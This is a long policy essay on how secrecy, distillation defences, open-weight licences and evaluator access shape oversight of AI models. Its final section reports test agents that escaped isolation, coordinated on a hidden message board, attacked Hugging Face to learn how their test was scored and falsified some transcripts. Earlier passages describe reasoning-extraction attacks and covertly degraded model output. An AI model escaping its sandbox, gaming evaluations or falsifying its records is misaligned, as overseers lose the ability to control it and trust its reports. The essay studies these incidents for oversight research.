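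OpenAI had a similar problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, describes operators who since July had been manipulating the company's models into repeating their protected reasoning. They did not break encryption or reach stored conversations. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Those tests cover attacks that OpenAI thought of, and a determined distiller may find others.

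### Whether protecting the model helps catch misuse

Trade secret law directly encourages some of the tools that providers use against misuse. Providers use logins to identify which account sent a request and terms of use as grounds to close the account, and both count as reasonable measures to protect secrecy. Tishler advises companies that sell access through an API to review how well they can detect unusual patterns of requests, because this will matter in any later lawsuit. In the OpenEvidence case, the company could also argue that Pathway had to impersonate someone to get past its check on medical licences, as Pathway allegedly did.

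Trade secret law requires much less of a provider than a good system for catching misuse would. To keep its weights protected, a provider has to guard the file and control who can reach it, but it does not have to read what customers ask. The law therefore gives providers a strong reason to control access and only a weak one to monitor use. For example, a bank with zero data retention learns no more about the weights than any other customer, so a court would be unlikely to hold that the arrangement forfeits trade secret protection.

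Fear of being copied gives providers a much stronger reason to monitor, and they would have it under almost any law. In its February announcement, Anthropic complained of broken terms and regional restrictions and argued mainly from national security, without mentioning trade secrets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called distillation a technical problem. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. Even with better legal protection, a company would still need to do this work, because it would need the records to prove its case.

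Tools built against copying have also caught other misuse, mainly because the customers overlap. The operators of the deceptive dating apps described earlier reached Claude through Chinese resellers, and the relay that carried the smallpox-related grant application shared its network connections with a banned group of accounts. Anthropic often cuts off such users when it acts against resellers in general, before it knows what the users are doing. Its identity checks on suspected resellers hinder fraudsters as well as competitors.

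Safeguards against criminal use can also protect a developer's commercial asset by making a model harder to copy. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable. Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks interfered so often that Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees thought were less well guarded.

The overlap is smaller for people who use a model to do harm on their own. Distillers send huge numbers of similar requests and concentrate on commercially valuable skills such as coding. Someone planning an attack might send 20 messages from a single account in their own name. A system that compares thousands of accounts for signs of coordination would not detect that person.

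### Costs to honest users

Hidden reasoning is the clearest case where protecting a model makes its use harder to oversee. Suppose an AI agent reorganising a company's customer database mistakes some records for duplicates and prepares to delete them. An engineer who could read the full reasoning might see the mistake in time, but a summary might leave it out. O'Shei raises this objection to OpenAI's new defences. He argues that users pay for the reasoning and that, although it is not always reliable, it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

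The provider can still read the reasoning on its own servers, so hiding it moves oversight from the customer to the provider. This matters a great deal for the database, because only the customer knows which records are real, but it may not matter much for signs of bioweapons research, which the provider is better placed to recognise. Providers already give customers whose identity they have verified access to some restricted abilities. They could preserve some customer oversight by showing verified customers the full reasoning too, but those customers could leak or sell it.

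Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Fable 5. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it added safeguards that would make Claude less effective at such work. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users would not see these safeguards, unlike the ones for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. An engineer working on a rival model might therefore get worse code without finding out why. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

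Anthropic apologised within days. It said that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms, but called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison also quotes. The episode shows that wanting to prevent competition can distort a safety system. Silent sabotage is especially bad for oversight because a customer who gets a weak answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability, made a mistake or was deliberately weakened.

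The newer defences have the same drawback to a lesser degree. If 0.1% of honest requests set off the classifiers, a customer who sends a million honest requests a month will pay for 1,000 that Anthropic wrongly blocked. Anthropic acknowledges this, and the actual rate may be well below the 0.1% limit.

It is hard to tell whether providers generally police copying more strictly than harmful use. Providers do not publish how many staff work on each, and comparing the number of bans would be misleading because one distiller may use thousands of accounts. The false alarm rate of Anthropic's copying classifiers is reportedly close to that of its bioweapons safeguards, so the company has put serious effort into them. But Alibaba carried out 151 million exchanges in three months, which suggests that copying had been fairly easy until the autumn.

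### Lawsuits and proposed laws

Companies have turned to trade secret suits partly because AI has so little other legal protection, according to lawyers interviewed in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the complaint in February 2026 and the next on June 15, this time permanently. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

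The case was about people changing jobs, which trade secret law has dealt with for generations, and xAI still could not connect its former engineer's knowledge to anything OpenAI did. A company suing over distillation would have to connect millions of answers to the abilities of a finished model. In May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on whether distillation is misappropriation. Anthropic responded to the campaigns it found with bans, better classifiers and warnings to other companies and the authorities, but announced no lawsuits against the distillers in either report.

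Part of the reason may be that the accused companies are in China. 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, notes that using thousands of false accounts might violate the federal hacking statute, but that US authorities would struggle to prosecute people abroad or enforce a judgment against them. It also notes that a model's answers are not usually trade secrets in themselves.

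The US government has therefore looked to sanctions and trade restrictions. According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank, the White House issued a memorandum on April 23, 2026, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. H.R. 8283, a House bill, would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that systematically copy these models. By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill unanimously, an early step towards becoming law.

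Another proposal would set standards for the providers themselves. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, could lead work on minimum defences against distillation. Such standards could affect oversight more than sanctions would. If they called for identity checks and records of suspicious activity, smaller providers that now do little monitoring might adopt tools that also help against misuse. They might equally decide that hiding their models' reasoning is the cheapest way to comply.

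### Learning from other people's work

AI companies trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking permission, and defend this in court as fair use. But they forbid others to train models on their models' output. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included the phrase "How the turn tables" in its headline.

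The US government has taken both positions as well. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department supported OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers, calling its training on their work "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, the security agencies warned about Chinese distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the government cannot consistently hold both positions.

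One reply is that distillers lie to get access. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, distinguishes distillation as a training method from the use of false identities to get into a competitor's service. Breaking a user agreement is usually a civil matter, while fraud can be a crime. This reply is fair for the Chinese campaigns, which allegedly involved stolen cards and thousands of invented customers. It does not justify the terms themselves, which also forbid an honest customer who pays full price from training a competing model on the answers. AI companies also collected text from some websites that did not welcome them.

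Another reply is that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation*. Classifiers and account checks stay on the original provider's servers, and a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. If the distiller then publishes the student's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

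This is a serious concern, but copying is only part of it. A company that trained an equally capable model on its own and released it without safeguards would create the same danger, while one that distilled Claude and then added good safeguards would create much less. This is a stronger argument for rules on how anyone may release a powerful model than for a ban on learning from competitors.

Its strength also depends on how much distillation contributes. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find this out before adding restrictions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also treats the size of the benefit as the core question. Anthropic's experiments suggest a large benefit for coding, but War on the Rocks credits Moonshot with developing some abilities itself and expects that ending distillation would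 slow Chinese progress but not stop it. On that view, better defences would only delay the point at which models with similar abilities run on machines where no American provider can see how people use them.

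## Downloadable models and the use that no provider sees

In early November 2026, Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude, posted the weights of its best model on Hugging Face. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and Moonshot receives no record of what users ask it.

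Moonshot had commercial reasons for giving up that control. According to the technology blog Interconnected, the company's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest. Open release won Moonshot users abroad, including some who would not have sent sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot also needed other companies to help run Kimi K3, because it was so short of computing power that it paused new sign-ups after launching the model in July. Amazon, which released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, can earn money by renting out the machines that run it. Both companies released their weights without waiting for firmer legal rights in them.

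### What the licences forbid

Some terms in open-weight licences forbid harmful conduct, as those in the OpenRAIL licences did, while others only protect the maker's business. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro builds, consists almost entirely of the second kind. People may use, change and sell the model "without restriction" as long as they obey the law and pass on the copyright notice. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule applies to a company that uses the model only internally.

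Amazon's licence for Ergo has the same $20 million threshold for hosting companies. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group. But Amazon also attaches a usage policy. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the terms, users may not commit fraud, attack other people's systems or deliberately get around the model's safeguards. Anyone who uses Ergo for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must test it, keep a person in charge and inform the end users. The licence has no rule about training other models on Ergo's output, which many API providers forbid.

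Other makers have changed their terms. DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, a short open source licence with no such list. Google had a prohibited use policy for earlier Gemma models but released Gemma 4 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral varies its terms by model. In December 2025 it barred companies with revenue above $20 million a month from using Devstral 2, a coding model, but released the smaller version under Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2026).

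| Model | Forbidden uses | Main business terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Only unlawful ones | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement; very popular products must show the model's name |
| Amazon Ergo | A list that includes fraud and hacking | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |
| Llama | A list written by Meta | Credit to Meta; companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |
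| Gemma 3 | A list written by Google | Few |
| Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | None | Keep the licence notice |
| Devstral 2 | None | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month may not use it |

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a usage policy for only 21.2% of them, while 61.4% had permissive licences. Alibaba had a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the licences nor the models' pages mentioned it.

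Nobody seems to have repeated the same count over several years, so these figures do not establish a trend. The changes at DeepSeek and Google suggest that restrictions on conduct are becoming rarer, though Amazon has just written new ones. Restrictions on hosting are clearly spreading. In July 2025 Moonshot asked large companies only to display the name of Kimi K2, and a year later it added the hosting rule. Competition probably explains both changes. Willison thought in April 2025 that Llama's licence had become a liability for Meta because rivals offered good models on easier terms. A list of forbidden uses may drive away some customers and brings in no money, whereas a hosting agreement can earn the maker a share of the revenue.

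A hosting rule is also much easier to enforce. A company that sells access to Kimi has to advertise, so Moonshot can find it with a web search. The company's lawyers would probably rather sign an agreement than test in court whether Moonshot owns any copyright in the weights. Moonshot cannot find fraudsters this way because they do not advertise, and they have no reason to read the licence.

### Lawsuits over misuse

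As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sued over a breach of its terms. No maker of an open-weight model appears to have sued over a forbidden use since. The nearest case involved a hosted model. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to access its Azure OpenAI service and had sold others tools for making forbidden images with it, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft relied mainly on federal statutes against hacking and similar conduct. It had noticed the stolen keys because the requests passed through its own service.

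Makers of open-weight models have mostly sent notices, as Meta did to the Heretic project. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face had versions of Ergo without its safeguards by the day after its release. A notice to the site would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Public authorities have had more success without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Such sites commonly run adapted versions of open-weight image generators. Chiu used California's unfair competition law, which lets some city attorneys sue on the public's behalf over illegal business practices. He did not have to prove that anyone owned the models or that the operators had accepted any terms. By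 the following summer, one operator had agreed to pay $100,000, and ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California.

In May 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to publish such images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. Henderson and Lemley had recommended direct bans of this kind. Chiu could find the websites because their operators were looking for customers, but even with the ban, a teenager who runs the same software at home to humiliate a classmate may go unnoticed until the picture circulates.

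### How far open models are behind

The monitoring described earlier is less useful if someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can download a model nearly as good as theirs. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the firm gave the model 55 points when it first appeared on Moonshot's API in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

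The gap between open and closed models varies a great deal between tasks. Amazon (2026) compared models of both kinds. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks and the closed model Opus 5.5 solved 71.3%. On private programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Kimi solved 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. On another private set, made up of extremely long tasks, Kimi solved 13.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. Amazon sells a competitor to Kimi and is a large investor in Anthropic, so these private results call for some caution. But they suggest that open models are furthest behind as agents that work alone for long periods. The gap hardly matters for phishing emails or fake news articles, which much older models could already write.

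In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones at hacking by six to seven months. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations in April 2026. If the same lag applied, a comparable open model would have been due around October or November. Restricting access to a closed model would therefore give defenders about half a year to fix their systems.

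A maker can lengthen this delay by leaving data on harmful skills out of a model's training. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This should last better than training a model to refuse, because a user who removes a refusal still has to teach the model the missing skill. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could still do that.

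Nobody can say how much misuse has already moved to open models, because no one has logs of their use. For example, Anthropic cannot see how Mali uses its phone surveillance system, because the finished system runs on local models.

Legitimate use is widespread. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

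### Who can still check for misuse

Many users of the largest open models will rent access, because few people own the necessary hardware. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. The company that hosts the model could monitor requests in the same ways as a model maker that runs its own API.

Hosts have little reason to be strict about misuse. On the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at the same price. A customer turned away by one host could try the other six. The K3 licence does not require hosts to look for misuse, although Moonshot could require it in its separate agreements with large hosts. Amazon writes the rules for Ergo and hosts it on Bedrock. But AWS states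 that Bedrock doesn't store conversation data, so Amazon may have nothing to search if it later suspects a violation.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines sees even less. It knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but it does not normally look at what customers do with them. AWS's terms let it ask customers to remove content it reasonably believes is illegal or breaks its acceptable use policy, but it usually needs a complaint or other outside sign to form that belief.

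Some large models can also run without any cloud company. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) advertises that the model can run on an Apple desktop computer. The model has 816 billion weights, which would take up 408 gigabytes at four bits each.

Meta can restrain such a model only before releasing it. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary for security and performance reasons.

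An organisation that runs a model itself can monitor how its staff use it. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, lists monitoring use and guarding against inappropriate content among the tasks that pass from the provider to the customer. A hospital may do these tasks better than an AI company could, since it knows which employees have a reason to ask about lethal doses. This arrangement fails when the person in charge of the model misuses it.

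When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the remaining oversight is mostly investigation after harm has occurred. The police can seize the computer and may find saved conversations on it, but they first need a suspect. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a model on her own computer, OpenAI would have had no warning to act on.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open weights see the lack of a supervising company as a benefit because it gives users privacy, independence from any one supplier and freedom to study the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, argues that only open weights make a model truly the user's property, and that this could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" if AI becomes central to the economy.

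By that summer, more than 230 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had signed an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company wanted open-weight models banned and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

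Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each party should answer for harm from the part it controls. The model's maker controls training and the decision to release. The download site controls file checks and what it tells people about a model's origin. The company that builds a product decides which data the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what to log. The user controls deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties.

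The theory works well when an AI agent deletes a company's records, because the people who set its permissions could have prevented the accident. It is weaker when one person downloads a model, removes its safeguards and runs it alone, because the only person in control is then the one who wants to do harm. Society can probably accept this for fraud and punish offenders afterwards, as it does with other tools, but punishment after an engineered epidemic would come much too late.

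Buytaert accepts that release is irreversible and that some models may be too dangerous to publish. He would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually. The United States would find the second condition hard to meet alone, because people could still download the best Chinese model.

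Astral Codex Ten is neutral on downloadable models and would rather wait before restricting them. The essay estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, which should give their makers time to warn everyone else. It also predicts that the first small disaster will provoke a government crackdown long before a large one happens. It concedes that the first serious attack might not be small, because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast. A ban passed after a disaster could stop new releases, but the model that caused the disaster would still be on thousands of disks. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for harms that society can absorb several times.

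### Government controls on weights and on access

Governments can control a hosted model through its provider, but for a downloadable model they have to control either the publication of the weights or each person who uses a copy. Export rules reflect this difference. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries, but it did not cover weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

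China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore need permission to install such a model on a bank's servers in Singapore, but not to sell the bank access to the same model on servers in Beijing. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules still exclude online access, they will give Chinese makers of restricted models a reason, unrelated to trade secrets or copyright, to host those models.

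Safety rules can also be lighter for open models. Cooley notes that the EU's AI Act excuses makers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the Act classes their models as a systemic risk. The White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models reportedly leave out open-weight models altogether.

Moonshot's hosting rule may make Kimi easier for the US government to restrict. A large American host of Kimi K3 now needs a contract with Moonshot. Sanctions would make that contract illegal, and the Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from rival countries on national security grounds. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks a plain download might count as an exempt transfer of information, which courts might not let the government forbid. An American company that downloads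 Kimi K3 for internal use needs no contract with Moonshot, so the government would have to ban the use itself and then find out which companies were still running it.

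## How secrecy limits outside testing and incident reporting

Keeping model weights and logs private helps a provider oversee its customers, but it makes the provider harder for anyone else to oversee. People outside Anthropic can study Claude only through channels that Anthropic controls, whereas anyone with the right hardware can examine Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking Moonshot. A provider with private weights and logs can see how customers use its model, while researchers, regulators and the public see mostly what the provider decides to show them. For example, they can read its threat reports but not the cases it left out.

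### What a tester can learn through an API

An API is often enough to show that a model will do something harmful, because one recorded answer can prove it. Showing that the model *won't* do something is much harder. Suppose a tester sends *n* prompts and the model behaves well every time. If it fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

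(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model that has given a tester 3,000 good answers could still fail about once in 1,000 conversations. For a provider that handles 10 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 daily failures. This estimate assumes that the tester's prompts resemble real use, which only someone with the provider's logs can check.

A tester often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters if someone later steals the weights without the filter. The provider can also change either one overnight, and then another researcher cannot repeat the test. As defences against distillation spread, customers see less of the reasoning behind each answer.

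*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what auditors gain from deeper access to a model. With the weights, a researcher can trace the model's internal calculations and use them to search for inputs that make it fail. The researcher can also retrain the model to see whether it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse. But the weights do not show how people use the model or what its maker knew before releasing it, so an auditor also needs logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. For example, outsiders can test Moonshot's Kimi freely because its weights are public, but they cannot see the company's training records.

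Some models have no public API, because companies use them internally before release or never release them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' full reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An ordinary customer could not have run METR's tests.

### Terms of use and the safe harbour

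Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to ask the model for output that its usage policy forbids. Reid Southen, a film illustrator, found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film stills. The company banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of such bans or of a lawsuit discourages useful research. They looked at the policies of seven AI companies. Some already promised to protect people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a leak of customer data, but these promises mostly didn't cover tests of a model's outputs.

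Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing problems. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close those researchers' accounts. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal by reading prompts, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers. Failing that, companies could offer a proper appeal against suspensions. More than 100 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an accompanying open letter.

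A promise not to close researchers' accounts probably matters more than a promise not to sue them. Henderson and Lemley found that providers had hardly ever sued users over their terms. But providers often close accounts. Defences against distillation have since made the problem worse for researchers who study whether outsiders can extract a model's hidden reasoning. Their requests look much like a distiller's, and Anthropic may now charge them for the requests it blocks.

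Other researchers worried about section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans breaking digital locks. A petition asked the Copyright Office to exempt people who test generative AI for bias, and supporters wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs as well. The Justice Department backed such research. The Office refused the exemption in October 2024, mainly because it did not think section 1201 caused the problem. Getting round a model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt generally does not count as breaking a lock under the law, and the researchers' difficulties came from account bans and terms of service. The decision suggested that much of their work was already lawful under the DMCA, but the Office had no power to make a company reopen an account.

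Some companies have changed their terms. After Longpre and colleagues circulated an early draft, OpenAI extended its promise to security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those who follow conditions such as the company's disclosure policy.

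These promises protect people who already have access or whom the provider accepts. The provider still decides who gets access, as with Shevlane's structured access.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has had more access to AI companies than almost any other outside group, so its assessments give a fair idea of the most access a cooperative company currently allows. It does not take payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

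In its public *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

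Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, even though nobody had censored METR.

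Earlier reviews had the same weakness. For a March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In May, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. A company that controls the evidence can therefore still receive an unfavorable review, but readers cannot check the reviewer's conclusion for themselves, whether it is favorable or not.

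### METR's November assessment of research speed

METR got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters for oversight because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than regulators and evaluators can follow.

METR had a small team at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time workers. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received direct access to those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*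 (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can examine part of the evidence, a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence from inside the company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

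Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

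The reason for the redactions is serious, because a rival that learned which research methods had worked could save months of work, and faster competitors might make the whole field more dangerous. But the redactions removed the evidence that readers most needed. The acceleration may soon level off if some stage of training still depends on slow human work, and it may continue if none does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and sees the public benchmarks as only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

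The assessment also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version of its risk report, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they would leave readers with different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

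METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR could not force Anthropic to cooperate. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

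Trade secret law only partly explains this. Anthropic would lose its trade secret rights in the evidence if it published it, but not if it showed it to evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. The law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to redact the public version, but not to keep anything from METR or a government agency that can protect confidential material. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

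### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

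They relied on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full written reasoning. The messages showed how the agents divided up the work. The reasoning was the best evidence of what each agent was trying to do and whether it recognised that the attack was outside its assigned task.

Even these records missed a small part of the agents' communication, and agents had falsified short passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

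Without OpenAI's consent, outsiders could have learned far less. Hugging Face could examine its own servers for traces of the intrusion and what the intruders had touched. But it had no access to the message board or the agents' reasoning, so it could not have counted the agents or established why they attacked. It might reasonably have concluded that they were human criminals using good software. A customer with an API account would have learned nothing about the incident, since it took place in an internal test, partly with a model OpenAI had not released.

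OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. It chose the dates they could cover, June 26 to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest.

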